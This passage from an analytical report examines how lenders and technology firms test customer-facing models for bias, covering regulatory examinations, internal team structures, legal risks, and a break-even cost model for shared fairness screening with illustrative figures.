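People interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' examinations did more than lawsuits to make lenders test their models for bias. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for a worker to complain, but financial regulators can inspect a lender's models routinely, even when they suspect nothing, and can order the lender to fix weaknesses before they start a formal case. One lawyer said regulators worried the lawyer's own team more than lawsuits did, because "we go through fair lending exams all the time".

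An examiner, unlike an applicant, can ask to see everyone's scores. Fair-lending teams used news of settlements at other firms to persuade colleagues to raise their own standards. One outside adviser had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and doubted that insurers would start unless forced to.

Examinations can also reward lenders for paperwork. Regulators gave little guidance on which measure to use or how large a disparity was acceptable. Some lenders used that freedom to try better methods, but others, according to a former regulator, mainly wanted "a credible performance" of a search that would satisfy the examiner.

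Oversight also depends on who runs the regulator. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB announced that it would stop assessing lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. That largely ended its review of disparate impact without any change in the law. The strongest pressure interviewees described has therefore weakened at the federal level. State law and the possibility of later lawsuits still give lenders some reason to continue testing, and it is too early to know how many have cut back.

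### When executives overrule the testers

A fair-lending team usually gives advice but does not make the final decision. An engineer explained that an executive may reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and keep the original, provided the business accepts the legal risk. A lawyer did not think lenders were expected to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity.

Executives and modellers also influence what counts as an alternative. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common measure of lending models, shows how well a model's scores separate people who default from people who repay. An adviser described modellers who had a model with a statistic of 0.50 and refused to consider one with 0.49. Some firms accepted no loss of performance.

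Two advisers found this inconsistent. One pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as customers change before retraining it, and asked why a decline of that size is unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity.

The comparison isn't decisive, because a lender expects to recover the lost performance when it retrains, while a less accurate model could cost money for as long as the lender uses it. On a $20 billion loan book, an extra 0.01 percentage points in annual losses would cost $2 million a year. But the comparison does show that firms already treat some differences as too small to act on. A firm could set that limit for all its models in advance, so that a team can't lower it when a fairer model appears.

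### Modellers who can't see the results

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for bias. Only the testers see customers' race or estimates of it, which keeps this information out of the model and helps the lender defend itself against a claim of disparate treatment.

Some lenders hide the test results from the modellers too. One engineer described being told to change a model after a bad result without being allowed to see the analysis, and so not knowing what to change. The modellers would send back a new version and wait for another result. Interviewees thought this had been workable for small, simple models but was a serious obstacle for larger ones. Another engineer, who had tried to bring the two teams together, cited the arrangement as one reason for leaving the company.

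Some firms now let one team both build a model and test it for bias. The modellers choose the best-performing version and record that decision before testing for disparate impact. Other firms give modellers limited access to group results through software like the bias estimator, and cap the number of times they can run it. Either approach tells the modellers which group is losing out without giving them anyone's race.

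The same legal caution affects which corrections lenders will use. Several interviewees thought that removing one feature at a time no longer worked for complex models. Their firms still preferred it, because regulators had accepted it for years and had not approved most newer methods. Some lenders compromised by training many models without demographic data, then using that data only to choose among them. Lawyers at different firms might disagree about whether to allow this, since each has to judge what a court or regulator would think.

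### The fear of creating evidence

One lawyer told Black and colleagues that voluntary testing could increase a firm's legal risk. A firm that never tests has no document showing that it knew about a disparity, but if a firm tests, finds a disparity and does nothing, a plaintiff may obtain the results and use them in court.

Regulation B lets a lender keep the results of some voluntary "self-tests" confidential if it acts to correct likely violations. The protection covers tests that produce new information, such as sending in matched fictitious applicants, but not an analysis of the lender's existing loan files. It would therefore usually not cover the statistical comparisons in a routine screen.

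A shared bias history makes the problem worse because it puts every bad result in one searchable place. A firm could have lawyers direct the tests and try to keep the results confidential as legal advice. But sharing the results widely could weaken the claim to confidentiality, and restricting access would stop other teams from learning from them.

The fear is reasonable, but not testing has risks too. In the Earnest settlement, the state objected to the company's failure to test. A firm without results also can't show that a suspected disparity is small or has a good explanation. The worst position is to have a record of a serious disparity and no response to it. Before it starts screening, a firm should therefore decide who has to respond to a bad result, and by when.

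### Technology companies without examiners

Technology companies offer a comparison because most of their products face no routine fairness examination. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Many teams learned of fairness problems from customers' complaints or the news, not from their own tests. They often lacked demographic data, and they wanted help collecting better training data while researchers were concentrating on algorithms. The study predates the widespread use of most of today's fairness tools, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

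More recent interviews suggest that some of these difficulties have persisted. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommendation systems at seven large technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewers asked them to describe a recent project before bringing up fairness, to see how central it was to their ordinary work.

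The practitioners struggled to find time for fairness and to communicate with legal, data and fairness teams that used different terms. They also found it hard to say whom a recommendation should be fair to. A shopping site that gives new sellers more exposure may show buyers products they want less, so it can do well on a test of sellers' exposure and badly on a test of buyers' satisfaction. Yan and colleagues published the study in 2025 but did the interviews in 2022, and practice may have changed since.

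The lenders' programmes look more organised than the work described in these accounts, with permanent teams, written procedures and a standard way to estimate race. But their staff report some of the same problems, including missing data on disability and the need to persuade colleagues who control the product. A legal duty seems more likely to make firms run the tests than act on the results.

### What interviews can and cannot show

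Researchers can learn from interviews why a procedure fails. One modeller, for example, had to fix a disparity without seeing the analysis, which no table of approval rates would reveal. But interviews are a poor way to estimate how common such problems are. Black and colleagues found many of their participants through professional contacts and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. People who agree to discuss fair lending may also work at firms with better programmes, or be more frustrated with those programmes than their colleagues are.

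None of these interview studies measured what happened to customers. A lender might follow all five steps and approve almost the same people as before, because it found no alternative or an executive rejected the one it found. Another might reduce a large disparity with a simple change that its staff didn't mention. The interviews are evidence that examinations lead lenders to test, but not that the testing makes lending fairer.

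To find out, researchers would need data on decisions. The change to Regulation B would let them compare lending before and after July 2026 in states with and without their own disparate-impact rules. If disparities grew more in the states without such rules, that would be evidence that the federal rule had been limiting disparities. Mortgages have the best public data on race, but the Fair Housing Act still covers them, so any effect there may be small. The effect would probably be larger for credit cards and car loans, but researchers would have to estimate those borrowers' race.

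## Whether routine screening saves money

AT&T's researchers expect a shared screening process to save money. A simple model, in which all costs and losses fall in the same year, can show the conditions under which it would.

### A break-even model

Suppose a firm has *n* projects. The shared system costs *F* however many projects use it, which pays for the database, the software and the staff who maintain them. Screening one project costs *t*. A share *s* of projects goes on to a full review, which costs *r*. Each project has a probability *p* of a serious disparity, the firm has a probability *d* of catching and fixing it, and an unfixed one costs the firm *L* on average. Compared with no checks, screening saves money when

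*n*(*pdL* − *t* − *sr*) > *F*.

The following figures are invented: *F* = $600,000, *t* = $500, *s* = 0.2, *r* = $20,000, *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.5 and *L* = $1 million. Screening then avoids an expected loss of $10,000 per project. The screen costs $500 and reviews cost an average of $4,000, which leaves $5,500 per project to cover *F*. The firm breaks even at about 109 projects a year. It would gain $1.05 million a year with 300 projects and lose $325,000 with 50.

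| Change to the invented figures | Gain per project before the fixed cost | Projects needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,500 | 109 |
| Half as many serious disparities (*p* = 0.01) | $500 | 1,200 |
| Twice as many full reviews (*s* = 0.4) | $1,500 | 400 |
| A more expensive screen (*t* = $5,000) | $1,000 | 600 |
| A smaller loss (*L* = $400,000) | −$500 | Never breaks even |

With the original figures, a firm with 300 projects spends $1.95 million, more than 60% of it on reviews. It carries out 60 reviews and fixes three serious disparities, at a total cost of $650,000 per disparity fixed. Raising the threshold for a review would save money, but the firm would miss more disparities.

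Reusing answers from earlier reviews lowers *r*. Dodwell and colleagues observe that similar projects in a large company often share legal requirements, fairness measures and lists of protected attributes. Suppose an earlier team has already answered the questions that take up half the work in a review, and 80% of new projects have a similar predecessor in the database. The average review then costs $20,000 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = $12,000, and the break-even point falls from 109 projects to 85. If only 1% of projects have a serious disparity, the break-even point falls from 1,200 to 286, so reuse matters most to firms where serious disparities are rare. Dodwell and colleagues suggest filling the database with existing projects at the start. This would bring the savings forward, but someone would have to document those projects.

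A firm with many customers gains more from screening because *L* tends to grow with the number of people affected. If a company had a tenth of the customers and *L* were $100,000, screening each project would cost $4,500 and avoid an expected loss of $1,000. The company would lose money however many projects it had, and might do better to review only its few riskiest models.

### Three alternatives to a shared screen

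Dodwell and colleagues mainly object to handling each project separately, but the comparison so far has been with no checks. The table compares the shared screen with three alternatives, again using invented figures. Reviews cost $12,000 under the shared system and $20,000 without it. A full review of every project would fix 90% of serious disparities instead of 50%, and a team working alone would spend $3,000 on its own screen.

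| What the firm would do otherwise | Saving per project before the fixed cost | Projects needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $7,100 | 85 |
| A full review of every project | $9,100 | 66 |
| A separate screen designed by each team | $4,100 | 146 |

Compared with reviewing everything, the shared screen saves $17,100 per project in costs but loses $8,000 by missing disparities that the reviews would have found. If *L* were $3 million, the loss would be $24,000, which is more than the savings, so the firm should review everything.

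The last row is closest to the claim in the AT&T paper. It doesn't depend on *p*, *d* or *L*, because both approaches find the same disparities. A firm could therefore test the claim without estimating the cost of a scandal, just by timing its reviews with and without access to earlier records. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

### The cost of tests and reviews

LinkedIn found that the screening calculations are cheap once the data are ready. Staff time costs more, and most published estimates of that cost come from related fields.

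*Beyond Ethics* (2025) itemises the estimated cost of fairness work on one medical product, a system that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes. The work adds $770,000 to a baseline of $3.44 million, or 22%. (The paper gives 18.3%, which is the share of the combined total.) This includes $20,000 for testing fairness measures, $40,000 for debiasing and $70,000 for dashboards that monitor fairness. The product needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, so a marketing model should cost much less. But the estimates suggest that monitoring can cost more than the first test, and that $500 per screen is realistic only if shared software automates nearly all the work.

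Eticas.ai says in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that it can offer audits "at a fraction of the cost of manual auditing services". The company sells auditing software, so it has an interest in the claim. The claim is plausible for the calculations, which software can repeat cheaply, but less plausible for judging whether a disparity is justified.

California has published more detailed estimates for its new rules on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. The rules apply from 1 January 2026, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). A study for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assumed that they would add 120 hours of work to a firm's first risk assessment, which comes to $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. This excludes work that earlier laws already required, and the study noted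 that a complete assessment typically takes several employees months. It expected compliance with the rules on automated decisions to take four to six hours a day for 60 working days, costing each firm $21,874 to $32,810.

These rules deal largely with privacy, notices and opt-outs, so the totals don't measure the cost of a bias review. The wages and hours are still a useful check on the invented figures. If a full review took 500 hours at the study's rate for software developers, $91.14 an hour, it would cost about $45,600, and the original break-even point would rise from 109 projects to about 1,550.

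The study also assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, in the case of cybersecurity audits because firms could reuse a system they had already built. This supports the idea that retesting the same model gets cheaper, but one team's review may not help another team with a different model. Costs fall less consistently in the California Privacy Protection Agency's later *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in 2025. It puts a typical business's initial cost at $6,058 to $65,312 and its annual cost afterwards at $20,431. The annual cost is 31% of the highest initial figure but more than three times the lowest.

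Some indirect evidence suggests that larger firms have a cost advantage. The 2024 study estimated that a cybersecurity audit would cost $56,250 for a firm with revenue below $100 million and $362,500 for one with revenue above $1 billion. That is more than 0.056% of the smaller firm's revenue but less than 0.037% of the larger firm's. The estimates came from conversations with people in the industry, not from firms' accounts.

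Research on fairness methods rarely measures staff time. Parziale and colleagues cite a survey in which practitioners rated rebalancing data as low effort and transforming it as medium to high effort, but a firm can't turn such ratings into a value for *r*.

### The chance of finding and fixing a disparity

There appear to be no published figures for *s*, the share of customer-facing models that a screen would flag, or for *p*, the share with a serious disparity. A firm could estimate *p* by testing a random sample of its own models, but the estimate would be rough. If it tested 300 models and found six serious disparities, the 95% interval for *p* would run from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With the other original figures unchanged, screening would never pay for itself at the bottom of that range, but would do so with about 35 projects at the top.

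The value of *d* depends on managers as well as tests. If a screen detects 70% of serious disparities and executives accept a correction for 70% of those, the firm fixes 49%. Interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that the second percentage could be low. One adviser said modellers would argue that even a change of 0.000001 in a model's AUC was meaningful.

The model also omits the cost of the correction itself, such as lost accuracy or extra discounts. If each correction cost $100,000, the break-even point would rise from 109 projects to 133.

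### Legal costs and repairs

An average loss of $1 million could come from a few very expensive cases. Ally Bank settled over car loans for $98 million, while Earnest settled for $2.5 million. If one serious disparity in a hundred cost a firm $98 million and the rest cost nothing, the average would be $980,000, close to the invented figure. A firm that fixed three serious disparities a year would then have a 3% chance each year of preventing a $98 million loss. Even if the programme saved money on average, it would prevent no loss in most years, so a firm can't judge it from a few years of its own accounts.

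Settlement amounts don't include lawyers' fees. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022) cites a survey of Fortune 200 companies in which outside litigation costs averaged nearly $115 million in 2008. The figure covers lawsuits of every kind, so it doesn't show what a bias case costs.

Some fines are too small to justify much testing. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that penalties under New York City's law on automated hiring tools start at $500 for a first violation. This equals the hypothetical cost of one screen. The penalties rise with further violations, but a firm that expected only one penalty would have little financial reason to comply.

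Repairing a model before launch should be cheaper than repairing it afterwards, but good figures on the difference are lacking. Retraining may cost about the same either way, but after launch the firm may also have to answer complaints and compensate customers. In the earlier example of a firm with 50 million customers, group B missed discounts worth $18 million over a year. Repaying that would cost far more than the $40,000 that *Beyond Ethics* allows for debiasing. However, the $18 million would be part of *L* only if a law or public pressure made the firm repay it.

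### Investors and customers

News of a biased model could also hurt a company's share price. Researchers look for this with event studies, which compare a share's return on the day of the news with the return they would expect from the movement of the whole market. The difference, or abnormal return, is

*AR* = *R* − *α* − *βR*ₘ,

where *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's, and *α* and *β* describe how the share usually moves with the market. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2, a share that falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of −1.7%.

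Chinchankar's undergraduate thesis examined ten large American technology companies and found no consistent, statistically significant abnormal returns on days with news of biased AI. That doesn't rule out a substantial loss. If each company's shares typically vary by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the average fall across the ten companies would have to reach about 1.2%, or $12 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, to be statistically significant.

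The thesis also cites research finding that share prices almost never fall when authorities announce a penalty, even a record one. Investors may have expected the penalty by then, so penalties may still harm the company.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) reports a very different result, an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents at five American firms. It covers incidents of all kinds, and with so few firms, one collapse could dominate the average. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles and found that share prices reflected some kinds of AI risk but not others, with one of the clearer results concerning news about AI governance and regulation. None of this gives a usable estimate of what a biased customer model costs its owner.

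Customers may be more forgiving of a model than of an employee. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes an experiment in which more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance from a company that varied its prices by characteristics such as age and gender. Those told that an algorithm set the prices considered them fairer and were more willing to buy than those told that a sales manager set them.

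Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of discrimination against women in hiring. Their participants, who included employees of Norwegian technology firms, were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less likely to find the company legally liable, because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. Companies also gained less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. If customers react the same way, a firm that screens its models avoids a smaller penalty and earns a smaller reward than one that trains its staff to be fair.

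By contrast, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people dislike letting algorithms make these tradeoffs because they expect an algorithm simply to maximise some measured outcome. The findings are compatible, since someone can object to the use of an algorithm and still see less malice in what it does. Opinions about imagined companies are also a poor guide to how many real customers would leave.

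### Harm that never reaches the firm's accounts

Customers bear some of the harm from a disparity, and the firm may never pay for it. Let *H* be the average value of that unpaid harm. Screening is worthwhile for the firm and its customers together when

*n*(*pd*(*L* + *H*) − *t* − *sr*) > *F*.

Suppose *L* is $200,000 and *H* is $800,000, with the other figures as before. The firm spends $4,500 per project to avoid an expected loss of $2,000, so it loses money on screening however many projects it screens. If customers' losses are included, screening breaks even at 109 projects. A settlement that compensates customers moves some of the harm from *H* to *L*, so including that amount in both would double-count it.

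For a retention discount, *L* may be close to zero, because the firm faces little legal risk and few customers notice a disparity. A firm therefore has the least financial reason to screen the models whose disparities are hardest for outsiders to see.

Adding up the harm in dollars can also miss what is wrong with it. If a model gives a $60 discount to one customer instead of another, the total benefit to customers is the same, even if the wrong person lost out or members of one group keep losing out.

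Official estimates have the same gap. California's 2025 statement puts the benefits of its new rules at $282 billion over ten years and the costs at $4.8 billion, but the benefit it quantifies is reduced cybercrime. It lists less discrimination as a benefit without giving it a value. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, written for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted that the proposed rules would cause a substantial net loss to businesses, consumers and governments. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for compliance, but the disagreement still shows how much such totals depend on their assumptions.

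*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) proposes a "Fairness Value at Risk", which would express fairness risk as a sum of money. The measure is based on the damage to people's rights, which authorities would have to estimate for each violation. A firm could use it to rank projects by legal exposure, but it would not count unfair treatment that no authority penalises.

### When screening creates costs or becomes paperwork

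Screening can increase a firm's losses if the firm finds a disparity and does nothing, because the record may become evidence. Suppose the firm finds but does not fix 20% of its serious disparities, and the record adds an average of $500,000 to the cost of each. This reduces the gain per project by 0.02 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $2,000 and raises the break-even point from 109 projects to 171. Regulators may see some findings without a lawsuit. According to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, California's authorities may ask to review a company's risk assessment reports.

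If staff fill in the screening forms but fix only 10% of serious disparities, the expected loss avoided falls to $2,000 per project, which is less than the screen costs. This estimate assumes that the firm saves money only by fixing disparities. A lender can also save money by producing paperwork that satisfies an examiner, without helping any borrower. Evidence that a screening programme lowers legal costs would therefore not show that it makes the treatment of customers fairer.

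*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of people in industry, found that bias testing was usually informal, partly because staff lacked time and resources. More firms might screen routinely if it clearly saved money, but real savings may be hard for managers to see because they come mostly from avoiding rare losses.

### Profitable disparities

The most serious weakness of the business case is that some unfair treatment is profitable. Suppose an insurer earns an extra $3 million a year by charging higher prices to customers who have few alternatives, most of them from one ethnic group, and its expected legal and reputational loss is $1 million. Even if a full review measured the disparity perfectly, keeping it would still be more profitable. The AT&T researchers propose weighing the cost of the project database against the financial risk of bad publicity, which would help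 these customers only if that risk were large enough.

Regulators can change the calculation by increasing *L*, with larger penalties or a higher chance of discovery. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". But to stop the insurer, a penalty would have to raise its expected loss above $3 million. If the chance of getting caught were 5%, the penalty would need to exceed $60 million.

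Another reply is that a firm owes its customers fair treatment whether or not treating them fairly is profitable. Chinchankar describes two theories of a company's purpose. The economist Milton Friedman held that managers should increase profits for shareholders while obeying the law and ethical custom. The business scholar R. Edward Freeman held that a company must respect the rights of everyone it affects and balance their legitimate interests, even if this reduces profit. Freeman's theory clearly gives the insurer a reason to stop charging people more because they are easy to exploit. Friedman's might too, if the practice violates ethical custom. So even a manager who works only for shareholders can't settle the matter by comparing $3 million with $1 million.

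Some people who do this work already make moral arguments as well as financial ones. A lawyer in the lending study described asking colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?" The question might persuade an executive who is unmoved by a forecast of legal costs, but if a firm depends on such appeals, its treatment of customers will vary with who takes part in each decision.

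A duty to be fair doesn't require a firm to spend without limit looking for unfairness. In the original example, each serious disparity the firm fixes costs $650,000 to find. That may be too much if the customers affected miss a few small coupons, but not if they wrongly lose the chance of a mortgage. A firm that accepts the duty can still use the break-even model to choose between a shared screen and separate reviews, but it should not use the model to decide whether to keep a disparity it already knows it can't justify.
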